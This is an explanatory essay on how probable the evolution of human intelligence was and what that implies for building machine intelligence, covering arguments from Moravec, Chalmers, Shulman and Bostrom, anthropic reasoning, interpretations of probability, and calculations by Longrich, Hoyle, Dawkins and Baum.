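# How likely is intelligence to arise by chance? Arguments from human origins to machine intelligence

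## How is human evolution used as evidence about machine intelligence?

Human intelligence evolved through variation and natural selection, a process that involves no foresight. Some philosophers and computer scientists treat this history as evidence about artificial intelligence (AI). Their evolutionary argument is that if a blind process could produce human minds, then engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to build machines of comparable ability. Critics answer that human origins may have been a freak event on one planet, which would show nothing about what engineers can do. Choosing between these views requires estimating how probable it was that human intelligence would evolve. That is hard to estimate because it happened once, and harder still because nobody would be here to make the estimate if it had not happened.

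### Moravec and Chalmers

Hans Moravec, a computer scientist at Stanford University, gave an early version of the argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). The essay opens by describing clever animals, from octopuses and crows to dolphins and elephants. Moravec concluded that intelligence had evolved independently in two major branches of the animal kingdom, the vertebrates and the molluscs. These examples gave him "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He drew a comparison with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before any person managed it.

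He also used flight to argue that power matters. An aircraft with too little power for its weight is "heartbreakingly difficult" to get off the ground, but with enough power a roof shingle will fly. He estimated that the computers of 1976 were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems. He blamed that gap for AI's disappointing progress and thought that electronics could close it within a decade.

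Birds prove that flight is possible, but not that it is easy. Moravec tried to show that matching an evolved example is also feasible engineering in a companion essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978). He wrote that if a device is too difficult for our technology to build, we should not expect to find it in the living world either, and that, conversely, designing the equal of something that evolved is "not an impossibly difficult task". These are the same claim put in two ways, so neither supports the other. Taken literally, the claim was also false at the time, since no engineer in 1978 could build a bee, so he must have had the longer run in mind. His account of technology as a process much like evolution does give the claim some support, since people also try many possibilities, keep the best and combine them, and they do it orders of magnitude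 faster.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a short note, objected to the essay within three weeks. It is filed under the initials JMC, probably those of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, whom Moravec thanks in the essay. JMC shared the general optimism but saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the day would suffice, even with a billion times the processing power. He added that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". That remark is a reason not to copy nature's solutions, but it doesn't challenge the claim Moravec needed, that designers can reach whatever evolution has reached.

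In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, then we can produce AI before long. He concluded that there will be AI before long unless, for example, a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. He supported the second premise by arguing that evolution needs no prior intelligence, so people, who have some, should in principle produce AI much faster. By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, a much looser schedule than Moravec's. He had reason to be cautious, since he judged that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms more than thirty years after Moravec's essay.

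Chalmers listed several ways to resist the argument. Perhaps evolution had supernatural help, depended on a history too complex to duplicate, or needed "an enormous amount of luck". To clarify the dispute, he proposed inserting "mechanically and nonmiraculously" after "produced human-level intelligence" in both premises. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but anyone who thinks evolution needed extraordinary luck must then deny the first. The amendment moves the question of luck into the first premise without answering it, and Chalmers said only that this premise "remains plausible".

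### The premises, numbered

A closer analysis came two years later from Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, take "human-level" to mean matching or exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest. They separate two forms of the argument, which earlier writers had tended to run together. The argument from problem difficulty goes like this:

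- (1′) Evolution produced human intelligence.
- (2′) If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
- (3′) If it is non-hard for evolution, then building a human-level machine is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- (4′) If building one is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably manage it before too long.
- (5′) So engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long.

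The argument uses the history of life only to estimate how hard the problem is, so it doesn't depend on engineers imitating evolution. In effect, (3′) is the claim that it is not too difficult to search the space of possible algorithms for one that yields human-level intelligence on hardware people could feasibly build.

In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers do imitate evolution. They run genetic algorithms, which are programs that generate many candidate solutions, keep the better ones, vary them and repeat. This form keeps (1′) and (2′) and replaces the rest with a premise about computers:

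- (3″) Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection performed in our evolutionary past.
- (4″) So before long, genetic algorithms will produce results comparable to some of evolution's, human-level intelligence included.

Shulman and Bostrom thought (3″) was far out of reach by brute force, even after another century of steady hardware progress, so this form of the argument depends on finding methods much more efficient than nature's.

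Forecasters still use this kind of reasoning. In April 2026 the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, published a review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Biological Anchors framework as the most influential model of its type. Ajeya Cotra developed the framework in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy. She estimated the computation needed to train such an AI from several biological quantities, including all the computation that took place over the course of natural selection. An estimate based on that quantity is called an evolution anchor. Cotra combined her anchors with projections of future computing power and arrived at a median date of about 2050,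 which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text and then checked it, endorse no forecast of their own. They report that modest changes to the biological figures shift the forecast dates by decades, that the figures may not capture the computation that matters for intelligence, and that a better algorithm could make them obsolete. None of these objections concerns luck, but the evolution anchor depends on (2′) as much as the older arguments do. The computation evolution performed on Earth is a fair guide to how much is needed to produce intelligence only if Earth did not also need extreme luck.

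### Where the argument is weakest

Shulman and Bostrom regard premise (1′) of the argument from problem difficulty as well established and are willing to grant (4′). The two premises left to defend are that intelligence was non-hard for evolution (2′) and that what is non-hard for evolution is feasible for engineers (3′).

Relying on (3′) risks circularity. Someone might accept it because they are confident that AI researchers are good at finding clever new methods. But that confidence has to come from somewhere other than the evolutionary argument, and if it is strong enough, the argument is unnecessary, since sufficiently clever engineers could solve even problems that had been extremely difficult for evolution. So the argument is most useful to someone who thinks engineers can match a blind search but doubts that they can do much better.

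Premise (2′) infers a general claim about difficulty from a single success, and the opposing argument disputes that inference. It holds, roughly, that our existence rests on a long series of accidents. The essay *Observer selection effects* lists some candidates, including a stabilising moon, a giant planet that deflects comets, an unlikely chemical coincidence that produced cells, and a string of improbable evolutionary steps after that. If the whole series was a fluke, evolution's success is not evidence that the task was manageable, and it gives engineers no reason for optimism.

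If the fluke objection works, it removes a reason for optimism about machine intelligence, but it does not show that machine intelligence is infeasible. Engineers do not have to retrace the route that evolution took, and they can skip whole stretches of it. For instance, they have electricity, so they need not reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy. It also matters which steps in evolution required luck. Shulman and Bostrom think it unlikely that favourable geology or an absence of meteor impacts corresponds to any serious problem for AI designers, whereas luck in the evolution of the first neurons might.

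### Why a fluke would look the same from inside

Shulman and Bostrom use two hypotheses to show why the usual reason for dismissing such an objection is misleading here. That reason is that when something has happened, "it was not very difficult" is a better explanation than "it was astronomically lucky".

Under non-hard intelligence, many simple algorithms for intelligence exist, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to brains like ours. As originally worded, this hypothesis has human-level intelligence evolving on most planets that have life, though the argument needs only a fair share of them. Under hard intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Evolution then needs extraordinary luck, and only 1 life-bearing planet in 10^1000 (a 1 followed by a thousand zeros) ever produces human-level intelligence. That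 figure stands for "almost never" and is not a measurement. Many possible rates lie between the two hypotheses. If the rate were one planet in a million, for example, an engineer trying to repeat evolution would need about a million Earths' worth of computation, which is a large increase but far smaller than a factor of 10^1000.

Suppose the universe has enough planets for intelligence to evolve somewhere in both the hard and non-hard cases. In either case, every civilisation will find that evolution on its own planet led to intelligence, because planets where intelligence never evolved have no one to observe that. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Reasoning that tries to correct for such effects is called anthropic reasoning, after the "anthropic principle" in cosmology.

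In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to his commentators, Chalmers agreed that extraordinary luck, normally an improbable explanation, is not improbable in this case, and that this calls into question the inference from our evolution to the prospects of artificial evolution. He still thought the evolutionary argument worth taking seriously, but he therefore gave it "a secondary role" behind one based on the possibility of simulating a human brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour.

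### Putting numbers on it

Probability theory makes the effect precise. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The prior is one's credence in a hypothesis before some piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Divide the likelihood on one hypothesis by the likelihood on its rival and the result is the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the one over the other. The rule for updating, in terms of odds, is:

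posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

A milder pair of hypotheses makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Under the non-hard hypothesis, intelligence evolves on half of all life-bearing planets, and under the hard one, it evolves on 1 in 1,000. An astronomer starts with a credence of 20% in the non-hard hypothesis and 80% in the hard one, or odds of 1 to 4. She picks a life-bearing planet at random and observes a civilisation there. The probability of this observation is 0.5 if intelligence is non-hard and 0.001 if it is hard, so the Bayes factor is 500. Multiplying her initial odds by 500 gives 125 to 1, which raises her credence in the non-hard hypothesis from 20% to just over 99%.

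The inhabitants of that planet start with the same prior and also learn that intelligence evolved there. But they could not have learned anything else, because if intelligence had not evolved there, they would not exist. The likelihood of their observation is therefore 1 on both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor is 1 and their credence stays at 20%. If the hard hypothesis is the original one, that intelligence evolves on 1 planet in 10^1000, the astronomer's Bayes factor becomes enormous and theirs is still 1. We are in the inhabitants' position, but people who make the simple evolutionary argument reason as if we were in the astronomer's.

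A planet's inhabitants can use some of its history as evidence, even though they owe their existence to that history. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, the ability to navigate by echoes. Suppose we are evenly divided between thinking that it occurs on 1% of planets with observers like us and that it occurs on all of them. Observers can exist on a planet without echolocating animals, so finding some on Earth is evidence for the second hypothesis. The Bayes factor is 100, which raises our credence in that hypothesis from 50% to 100/101, or about 99%.

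The inhabitants' calculation depends on a disputed philosophical assumption, because it gives no weight to the fact that they exist. This fits the Self-Sampling Assumption (reasoning as if one were a random sample from all the observers in a chosen class), at least when the class contains only evolved intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (favouring hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist, given that one exists), their existence is powerful evidence that intelligence is not hard to evolve. If the Bayes factor is 1, the inhabitants simply keep their prior. In the example that was 20%, which was arbitrary because nobody has a tally of life-bearing planets from which to estimate a better figure.

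## What does it mean to give a one-off historical event a probability?

The astronomer's calculation used two kinds of probability. The figures of one planet in two and one in 1,000 were rates, meaning the share of life-bearing planets on which intelligence evolves. Her 20% was a credence, or degree of belief, about which of those rates is true. Someone who calls human evolution wildly improbable could mean either kind of probability, or something about the young Earth itself. Each of these claims needs evidence that a single history doesn't supply.

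### Frequencies

The philosopher Alan Hájek surveys the main interpretations of probability in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). The simplest treats a probability as a relative frequency, which is the number of cases in which the outcome occurred divided by the total number of cases counted. The set of cases counted is called the reference class. This works well for births or dice. But if a coin is only ever tossed once, the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, however fair the coin is. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Earth, taken alone, is a single case in which intelligence arose, so the frequency is 100%. Neither side in the dispute over human origins wants that answer, because it would make every unrepeated event that happened certain.

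The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted that single events have no probability. He defined probability only for a "collective", an endless sequence of outcomes in which the frequency of each outcome settles towards a fixed value. The frequency must also settle towards the same value in any subsequence picked by a rule that doesn't look at the outcomes being selected. MacTutor, a history of mathematics site, equates this second condition with the "impossibility of a gambling system". Yap, in a paper on teaching probability, recounts von Mises's example of "Mr. X", an insured man of forty. The death rate for such men describes the group. Applied to one person, von Mises wrote, the phrase "probability of death" has "no meaning at all for us". In a 1940 address, he said that the calculus of probability has no more to do with metaphysics than geometry or mechanics has.

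By his standard, "the probability that humans evolved" is meaningless. The nearest meaningful question is how often human-level intelligence would arise in an infinite series of planets of a specified kind. Hájek objects that this standard excludes too much, since no actual group is infinite and "probability of death" would therefore be meaningless even for a million people. A frequentist who accepts a large finite number still needs many planets of a specified kind. We have only one planet, and we can't determine from its history which kind it is a sample of.

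### Propensities

Physicists say that a particular radium atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years. To make sense of such statements, Karl Popper proposed in 1957 that a probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of a whole experimental set-up. At first he meant the tendency of a repeatable set-up to produce an outcome with a certain long-run frequency, a view that some critics thought risked becoming the same as von Mises's. By 1990 he was attributing propensities to particular physical situations. On this later view, the Earth of four billion years ago could have had a definite propensity to produce an intelligent species even if no other planet resembles it.

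That is probably what most people have in mind when they call human evolution a fluke, but it is hard to find out what the propensity was. Physicists can estimate a radium atom's propensity to decay by observing enormous numbers of radium atoms. When there are too few cases to count, a general law can sometimes be used instead. Hájek gives the example of a rare atom whose chance of decay follows from a formula that also covers more common ones. Biologists have no formula for calculating the chance of intelligence from the state of a young planet.

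It is also unclear how much of the physical situation to include. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the exact state of the early solar system and its surroundings settled that humans would evolve. The philosopher David Lewis held that under determinism every chance is either 0 or 1. One can get a probability between 0 and 1 by leaving out some details, for example by considering all the ways particles could have been arranged on a planet with the same temperature and chemistry. But the probability then depends on which details one leaves out.

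Propensities also seem to run only forwards in time, as Paul Humphreys argued in 1985. A sick patient has some tendency to test positive, but a positive result has no tendency to have come from a sick patient. Similarly, our existence has no tendency to have come from a planet where intelligence was easy to evolve, even if the early Earth had a tendency to produce us. The evolutionary argument depends on how likely it is that intelligence is hard to evolve given that we are here, so the probability it needs is a credence, not a propensity.

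### Credences

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti measured credences by betting. If your credence in an event is 30%, then 30p is the price you regard as fair for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. The event doesn't have to be repeatable, so credences can apply to single events.

Defining credences by betting prices gives an odd result for past events. We know that humans evolved, so a ticket that pays £1 if they did is worth £1, and our credence is 1. Any lower credence has to belong to someone who knew less, such as a visitor who inspected the Earth four billion years ago and didn't know what happened later. Lewis's "Principal Principle", which ties credences to physical chances, says that if you know an outcome has a chance of 1/2, your credence in it should also be 1/2, unless you have learned how things turned out. We already know how our own evolution turned out, so this exception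 applies to us. Anyone who gives a credence below 1 must therefore decide how much of our knowledge the imaginary visitor has.

Consistency does little to determine the visitor's probability. Someone whose credences break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, so the visitor shouldn't give 10% to intelligence evolving and 95% to it not evolving. But a probability of 10% or one in a trillion would be consistent, as long as the probabilities of intelligence evolving and not evolving add up to 100%.

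Under an older rule, the principle of indifference, we divide probability equally among the alternatives when we have no reason to favour any of them. If the alternatives are that intelligence evolves or that it doesn't, the probability that it evolves is 50%. But the visitor, knowing nothing more, could instead list eight alternatives: the planet fails at the first of seven hurdles, fails at the second, and so on, or passes all seven. The probability that intelligence evolves is then 12.5%.

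### The reference class problem

Suppose we had the catalogue of planets that frequentists would like. In this invented example, it covers a galaxy with 10 billion rocky planets, of which 10 million have life. A thousand of the planets with life have animals much like apes, and 100 of those thousand have a species with human-level intelligence. No other planet in the galaxy has such a species.

| Reference class | Planets in the class | Share with human-level intelligence |
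|---|---|---|
| Rocky planets | 10 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Planets with life | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Planets with apes | 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

Earth belongs to all three classes, and to many others, such as planets with one large moon. So even the complete catalogue doesn't give a single probability that intelligence would evolve here. Hájek gives the example of his chance of living to 80, which depends on whether he counts himself among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname.

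Using the narrowest available class doesn't fix this. Von Mises considered narrowing the class for Mr. X and found no place to stop, since each further fact about the man shrinks the group until he is the only member left. The class of planets exactly like Earth in every detail presumably has one member within reach of any telescope, so the frequency is again 100%.

The reference class problem is usually raised against frequentists, but Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it also affect the other informative interpretations of probability. Someone who treats probabilities as propensities has to say which features define the set-up, and someone who treats them as credences has to say which evidence they rest on. Hájek thinks part of the puzzle goes away once we accept that a probability is always of one thing given another. Intelligence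 has one probability given a rocky planet and another given a planet with life, and it is a mistake to look for one that is relative to nothing.

It is hard to decide which of these probabilities should guide us, even if we agree to use all the relevant evidence. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, observes that it is unclear what counts as relevant unless one already has some probabilities to go on. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, argues that telling doctors to treat a patient's risk as a credence doesn't help them much, because they still have to decide which objective facts should constrain it. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), nobody can find or even verify an ideal reference class with finite data and computation, so even plentiful data doesn't fully solve the problem.

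For the evolutionary argument, Shulman and Bostrom's two hypotheses do settle one choice, because both concern planets that already have life. A person who thinks that life itself is the rare thing can therefore accept non-hard intelligence, while agreeing that a rocky planet picked at random has almost no chance of producing anybody. Some disagreements about whether we are a fluke may be no more than this. (The observer class in the Self-Sampling Assumption calls for a similar choice.)

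### How finely to describe the outcome

A thoroughly shuffled deck of cards can be in any of 52 × 51 × 50 × … × 1 orders, written 52!, which is about 8 × 10^67. Each order has a probability of 1 in 52!, so it isn't surprising to deal one that improbable. The same deal also fits either "the top card is red" or "the top card is black", each of which had a probability of 1/2. The probability of an outcome therefore depends on how it is described, and adding detail to the description can make it as small as one likes.

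Histories of life have far more detail than a deck of cards. Suppose the first intelligent species on a planet could be any of 10^20 distinguishable kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 10^21. Then the probability of getting *Homo sapiens* is 1 in 10^21, but the probability of getting some intelligent species is 10^20 × 10^−21, or 10%. So a biologist who says humans would almost certainly not evolve again and one who says intelligence quite probably would can both be right.

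The evolutionary argument needs the coarser description, that some intelligent creature evolved, because the kind of body it had doesn't matter to an engineer who wants to build a machine with human-level ability. So accidents that only determined which kind of intelligent creature evolved are no objection to the argument. An accident matters only if most histories without it contain no intelligence, and a list of the lucky turns in our ancestry doesn't by itself show that.

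### Where to start

In *Evolution tells us we might be the only intelligent life* (2019), the palaeontologist Nick Longrich makes an unusually explicit case that intelligence arose by a fluke. He supposes that seven improbable innovations must occur on a planet: the origin of life, photosynthesis, complex cells, sex, complex animals, skeletons and, last, human-level intelligence. If each has a 10% chance of evolving, he calculates, the odds of intelligence are one in 10 million.

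Longrich stresses that these events depended on one another. Bones needed complex animals, which needed complex cells, which needed the oxygen that photosynthesis made. This doesn't spoil the multiplication, provided that each 10% is the chance of an innovation on a planet that already has the earlier ones:

P(all seven) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × …

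But the formula's answer varies widely depending on where one starts, even with the same seven innovations, in the order he lists them, and the same 10%.

| Stage already reached | Innovations still to come | Probability of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Habitable but lifeless planet | 7 | 1 in 10 million |
| Life | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| Complex cells | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Complex animals | 2 | 1 in 100 |
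| Skeletons | 1 | 1 in 10 |

We don't have to start with a habitable planet either. If we included the chance that a star has such a planet, or that a galaxy has such a star, the total probability would keep shrinking. Two writers whose odds of human evolution differ by a factor of a million may therefore agree about every step and simply have started at different points. Comparing the odds of evolution with the odds of building AI requires the same care, because engineers have their own starting point.

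### How many steps to list

Longrich asks readers to imagine the 10% figure and doesn't claim to have measured it. He then suggests that the chance might be lower, perhaps 1% for each innovation, because photosynthesis took a series of adaptations in proteins, pigments and membranes, and complex animals needed nerves, muscles and mouths. At 1% each, intelligence would evolve on only 1 in 100 trillion (10^14) habitable worlds.

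A 1% chance is the same as two successive steps with a 10% chance each. If we split every innovation into three steps, as the example of proteins, pigments and membranes suggests, and give each step a 10% chance, we get 21 steps and odds of 1 in 10^21, without having learned anything new about the history of life. If we instead list only two steps, the origin of life and everything after it, at 10% each, the odds are 1 in 100.

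It is a mistake to assign 10% to every item on the list regardless of how the list is divided. If an innovation really has a 10% chance and we divide it into three equally difficult parts, each part must have a chance of about 46%, since 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 is roughly 0.1, and the overall probability stays the same. So a long list of steps doesn't by itself show that the outcome was improbable. That also takes an estimate, from outside the list, of how hard the steps are. Giving each factor a range of values instead of a single one better reflects our ignorance, but it doesn't settle what belongs on the list. Longrich thinks the chances are low because each innovation seems to have evolved only once. Whether or not that is strong evidence, it is the right kind, because it bears on how hard the steps are.

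These choices greatly change how many planets with intelligent life we should expect. Longrich puts the Milky Way at more than 100 billion stars and the visible universe at more than a trillion galaxies, with at least as many planets as stars. That makes very roughly 10^11 planets in our galaxy and, if other galaxies are like it, 10^23 in the visible universe. If every planet were habitable, odds of 1 in 10 million would give our galaxy about 10,000 planets with intelligent life. At 1 in 100 trillion, a galaxy like ours would have only about one chance in a thousand of having even one, though the visible universe would still have about a billion. Longrich says that we might be alone even in the visible universe if habitable worlds are rare. With his 1%, that would require only about one planet in a billion to be habitable.

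A list can also be too narrow. Multiplying along one chain gives the probability of reaching intelligence by that route, but the probability of reaching it at all is the sum over every route. If there were 1,000 separate routes, each with a chance of 1 in 10 million and no overlap, the total would be 1 in 10,000. Longrich's list includes skeletons because bones let large animals move onto land, but intelligence may not have needed bones, since Moravec's clever octopuses have none. Nobody can list all the routes, so even if all its factors are correct, such a calculation gives only a lower limit on the chance of intelligence.

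### Improbable compared with what?

Even if somebody established that human evolution had a very low probability, this would not count against the theory that implies it. Elliott Sober explains why in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* (2002). He is responding to the intelligent design movement, whose members argue that complex organs are too improbable to have evolved without a designer, but his reasoning applies more generally.

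If a theory implies that something won't happen and it does, the theory is false. Sober argues that this inference fails when the theory implies only that the event probably won't happen. The chance of drawing the seven of hearts from a normal, well-shuffled deck is 1/52, but if you draw it, you don't conclude that the deck was probably rigged.

Sober also argues that a theory need not lose any credibility when an event it made improbable occurs. He uses an example from the statistician Richard Royall. Suppose you own two urns. In one, 2% of the balls are white, and in the other, only 0.0001% are. Your valet brings you one of them, and you want to test the hypothesis that it is the urn with 2% white balls. You draw a ball and it is white. That is improbable if the hypothesis is true, but it is 20,000 times more probable than it would be if the alternative were true, so it is strong evidence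 for the hypothesis.

Sober adopts the Law of Likelihood, by which an observation favours one hypothesis over another if and only if it is more probable on the first than on the second (a Bayes factor greater than 1). This holds however small the two probabilities are.

This also makes the problem of description much less serious. Suppose that 1,000 tosses of a coin give 600 heads. If the coin is fair, the exact sequence had a probability of about 1 in 10^301. The probability of getting 600 heads in any order is far larger, because so many sequences have 600 heads. Under either description, though, the observation favours a coin that lands heads 60% of the time over a fair coin by a factor of about 560 million, because the number of possible orders multiplies both probabilities and cancels out. The descriptions agree because the order of the tosses carries no information about the bias. When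 the extra detail does bear on the choice between hypotheses, leaving it out discards evidence.

Sober accuses the biologist Richard Dawkins of rejecting theories without comparing them with a rival. Dawkins proposed a limit on how much luck a theory of the origin of life may assume. He supposed there are at most about 100 billion billion (10^20) suitable planets, so we may reject any theory on which the chance of life on Earth was smaller than 1 in 10^20. Sober replies that planets differ in how favourable they are to life. Dawkins's limit allows that Earth was unusually favourable but rules out, without evidence, that it was unusually unfavourable.

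Part of Dawkins's idea survives if we compare a theory with a rival. Suppose that on one theory life starts on each suitable planet with a probability of 1 in 10^25. The chance of life on at least one of 10^20 planets is then only 1 in 100,000. On a rival theory with a probability of 1 in 10^10 per planet, life somewhere is almost certain. The existence of life then favours the rival by a factor of 100,000, if we can count it as evidence at all, which is disputed because of observation selection effects. It counts against the first theory only in comparison with the rival, and a probability below 1 in 10^20 per planet does not by itself make a theory false.

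The same goes for Longrich's 1 in 100 trillion. That figure is the probability of intelligence *if* the steps are as hard as he imagines, not the probability that they are that hard. It doesn't count for or against his view until we compare it with the probability of intelligence under another view. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of *Evidence and Evolution*, Sober (2012) says the "lazy way" to test a hypothesis is to attack one competitor and declare one's own the only survivor. People who think intelligence was easy to evolve can be lazy in this way too, if they only point to the tiny probabilities in the fluke story.

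*Evidence and Evolution*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that Sober's approach gives no objective likelihood to a hypothesis that combines several others. The hypothesis that intelligence is not hard to evolve is of this kind. It might cover, for example, any rate from 1% to 100% of life-bearing planets. If we spread our credence evenly over that range, the chance that a random planet with life has intelligence is about 50%. If we spread it evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 1–10% gets as much credence as 10–100%, the chance is about 21%. Neither choice is more objective. For such cases Sober recommends statistical methods that compare models by how well they fit the data, but one planet provides very little data.

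### Testing a credence about a single event

The Law of Likelihood does not determine which hypothesis to believe. According to a *Critical Notice* of Sober's book, comparing likelihoods requires no prior, while Bayesians can conclude which hypothesis to believe but must start from a prior, which they often have no non-arbitrary way to choose.

Bayesians reasonably reply that we can't do without credences about single events. Insurers, juries and voters all act on them. We can also test such credences as a group, even though each event happens only once. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 200 unrelated events, about 140 of them should occur. If only 90 do, her method is faulty.

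A credence about a unique event can also affect what we should expect of events that can be observed many times. Suppose one person thinks that life, the first item on Longrich's list, starts on 10% of habitable planets, and another thinks it starts on one in a million. If astronomers could examine 50 habitable planets, finding no life would favour the second view by a factor of about 190, and finding life on at least one would favour the first by a factor of about 20,000. Provided that any life there began independently of life on Earth, we would be here to read the results either way, so this evidence is free of the selection effect that spoils the evidence from Earth.

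Tests of this kind don't address the hardest parts of the problem. A good record of forecasting elections or the weather is little evidence of good judgement about the origin of complex cells, and no one has a record on questions like that. The survey would test estimates of how often life arises, but it would not directly test the steps from life to intelligence. We would also still need a basis for choosing priors. Strong evidence would bring people with different priors close to agreement, but the evidence we have now is weak.

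Very small probabilities are even harder to test. Splitting each of Longrich's innovations into three turned 1 in 10 million into 1 in 10^21. Suppose astronomers surveyed a million habitable planets and found no intelligence on any of them. The chance of that result is about 90% at the first rate and almost exactly 100% at the second. The Bayes factor is therefore only about 1.1, so the survey would barely help us choose between the two rates, even though they differ by a factor of 100 trillion.

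## How likely is intelligence to be assembled by chance alone?

People who say that intelligence arose "by chance" may mean any of three processes. In random assembly, all the parts fall into a working arrangement in a single draw. In cumulative selection, variations are random but the useful ones survive and multiply, so new variations build on what already works. In path luck, an event such as an early mutation or a meteor strike can steer selection towards one set of adaptations and away from another. The most extreme odds in this debate, far lower than Longrich's, come from calculations about random assembly, and biologists don't think that intelligence arose that way.

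### Hoyle's junkyard

In a 1982 radio lecture, the British astronomer Fred Hoyle described a junkyard containing all the parts of a Boeing 747 in disarray, and asked how likely it was that a whirlwind blowing through would leave a complete aircraft, ready to fly. Korthof (1999), who traced the comparison through decades of books on evolution, links it to Hoyle's figure of 1 in 10^40,000 for the chance that 2,000 proteins, each a chain of 200 amino acids, would form spontaneously.

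Hoyle's figure of 1 in 10^40,000 comes from giving each of 2,000 proteins a chance of 1 in 10^20 and multiplying those chances together. He allowed many different chains to count as each protein. Living things use 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 200 has 20^200, or about 10^260, possible sequences, and a chance of 1 in 10^20 amounts to fixing only about 15 of the 200 positions. The figure is so extreme because the calculation requires all 2,000 proteins to appear from nothing in one random trial.

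Korthof quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith's reply that "no biologist imagines that complex structures arise in a single step". A modern protein descends from earlier proteins that already worked. The whirlwind analogy therefore has no bearing on whether apes were likely to evolve human-level intelligence, since apes already had working cells, nerves and brains for selection to modify.

Korthof objects that many such replies overlook Hoyle's actual subject, the origin of life. Selection needs something that copies itself, so it can't explain how the first self-copying system arose. This is a fair point, but it doesn't justify Hoyle's number, because that first system may not have needed 2,000 proteins. Nobody knows how simple it could have been, so the odds of its random assembly are also unknown.

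Hoyle concluded that life did not begin on Earth, and Hoyle and Wickramasinghe (1981) argued in *Astronomy or Biology?* that all life, from single cells to mammals, must have arrived from space. But an origin in space helps little, because, as *The Anthropic Principle and the Duration of the Cosmological Past* points out, it gives random processes a larger region to work in, but still a finite one. Trying on all of the visible universe's roughly 10^23 planets would improve the odds only to 1 in 10^39,977. Hoyle thought it better to suppose that the origin of life was "a deliberate intellectual act". Under Sober's Law of Likelihood, however, the existence of life favours any hypothesis that makes life more probable than random assembly does, and chemistry that builds up in stages may be one.

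### Keeping partial successes

Richard Dawkins illustrated cumulative selection in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The line has 28 characters, each one of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28, or about 10^40, possible strings. A computer typing ten million random strings a second since the universe began would have produced fewer than 10^25 of them.

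Dawkins wrote a program that starts from a random string and makes many copies of it, with occasional random errors. It keeps the copy closest to a target phrase and repeats the process with that copy. In the run he described, it reached the phrase in 43 generations.

A simpler procedure shows why this is so much faster. Suppose we guess one character at a time and keep it once it is right. Each character takes 27 guesses on average, so the whole phrase takes about 28 × 27 = 756. Random assembly has to get all 28 characters right at once, so the 27s are multiplied together instead of added, and the average rises to 27^28 guesses.

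Dawkins warned that the program is misleading as a model of nature because its target is fixed in advance. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms survive and reproduce at the time, and has no distant goal.

The program's reward for every correct letter matters even more for the evolutionary argument. If the program rewarded only complete words, METHINKS would have to appear all at once, which would take about 27^8, or 280 billion, attempts. If it rewarded only the complete phrase, selection could not favor partial matches, and the number of attempts would return to 10^40. Cumulative selection is powerful only where there are useful intermediate steps, and Dawkins built those into the program. The hypotheses of hard and non-hard intelligence differ on whether nature had such steps all the way to human-level intelligence.

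### Counting the creatures

Eric Baum, a physicist who became an AI researcher, applied the same contrast to real evolution in *What Is Thought?* (2004). Shulman and Bostrom give his very rough estimate of how many creatures have ever lived as between 10^30 and 10^40. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes a passage in which Baum uses 10^35 as the number of creatures that evolution "ran through" on the way to humans.

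Baum treats a genome as a computer program and each creature as a test of one program. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so 10^35 creatures are enough to test every program of up to about 116 bits, though Baum put the limit at roughly 100. His uncertainty about the number of creatures hardly matters, because even 10^40 would only be enough for programs of up to about 133 bits. He estimated that the program in human DNA is about 80 million bits long, and trying every string of that length would take around 10^24,000,000 tests.

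He concluded that evolution cannot have found our genome by brute force, which means trying possibilities without using the results of earlier trials. It must have used a much more efficient search. For example, he imagined a method that finds the best n-bit program after only n^4 trials. For 80 million bits, that is about 4 × 10^31 trials, which 10^35 creatures could carry out.

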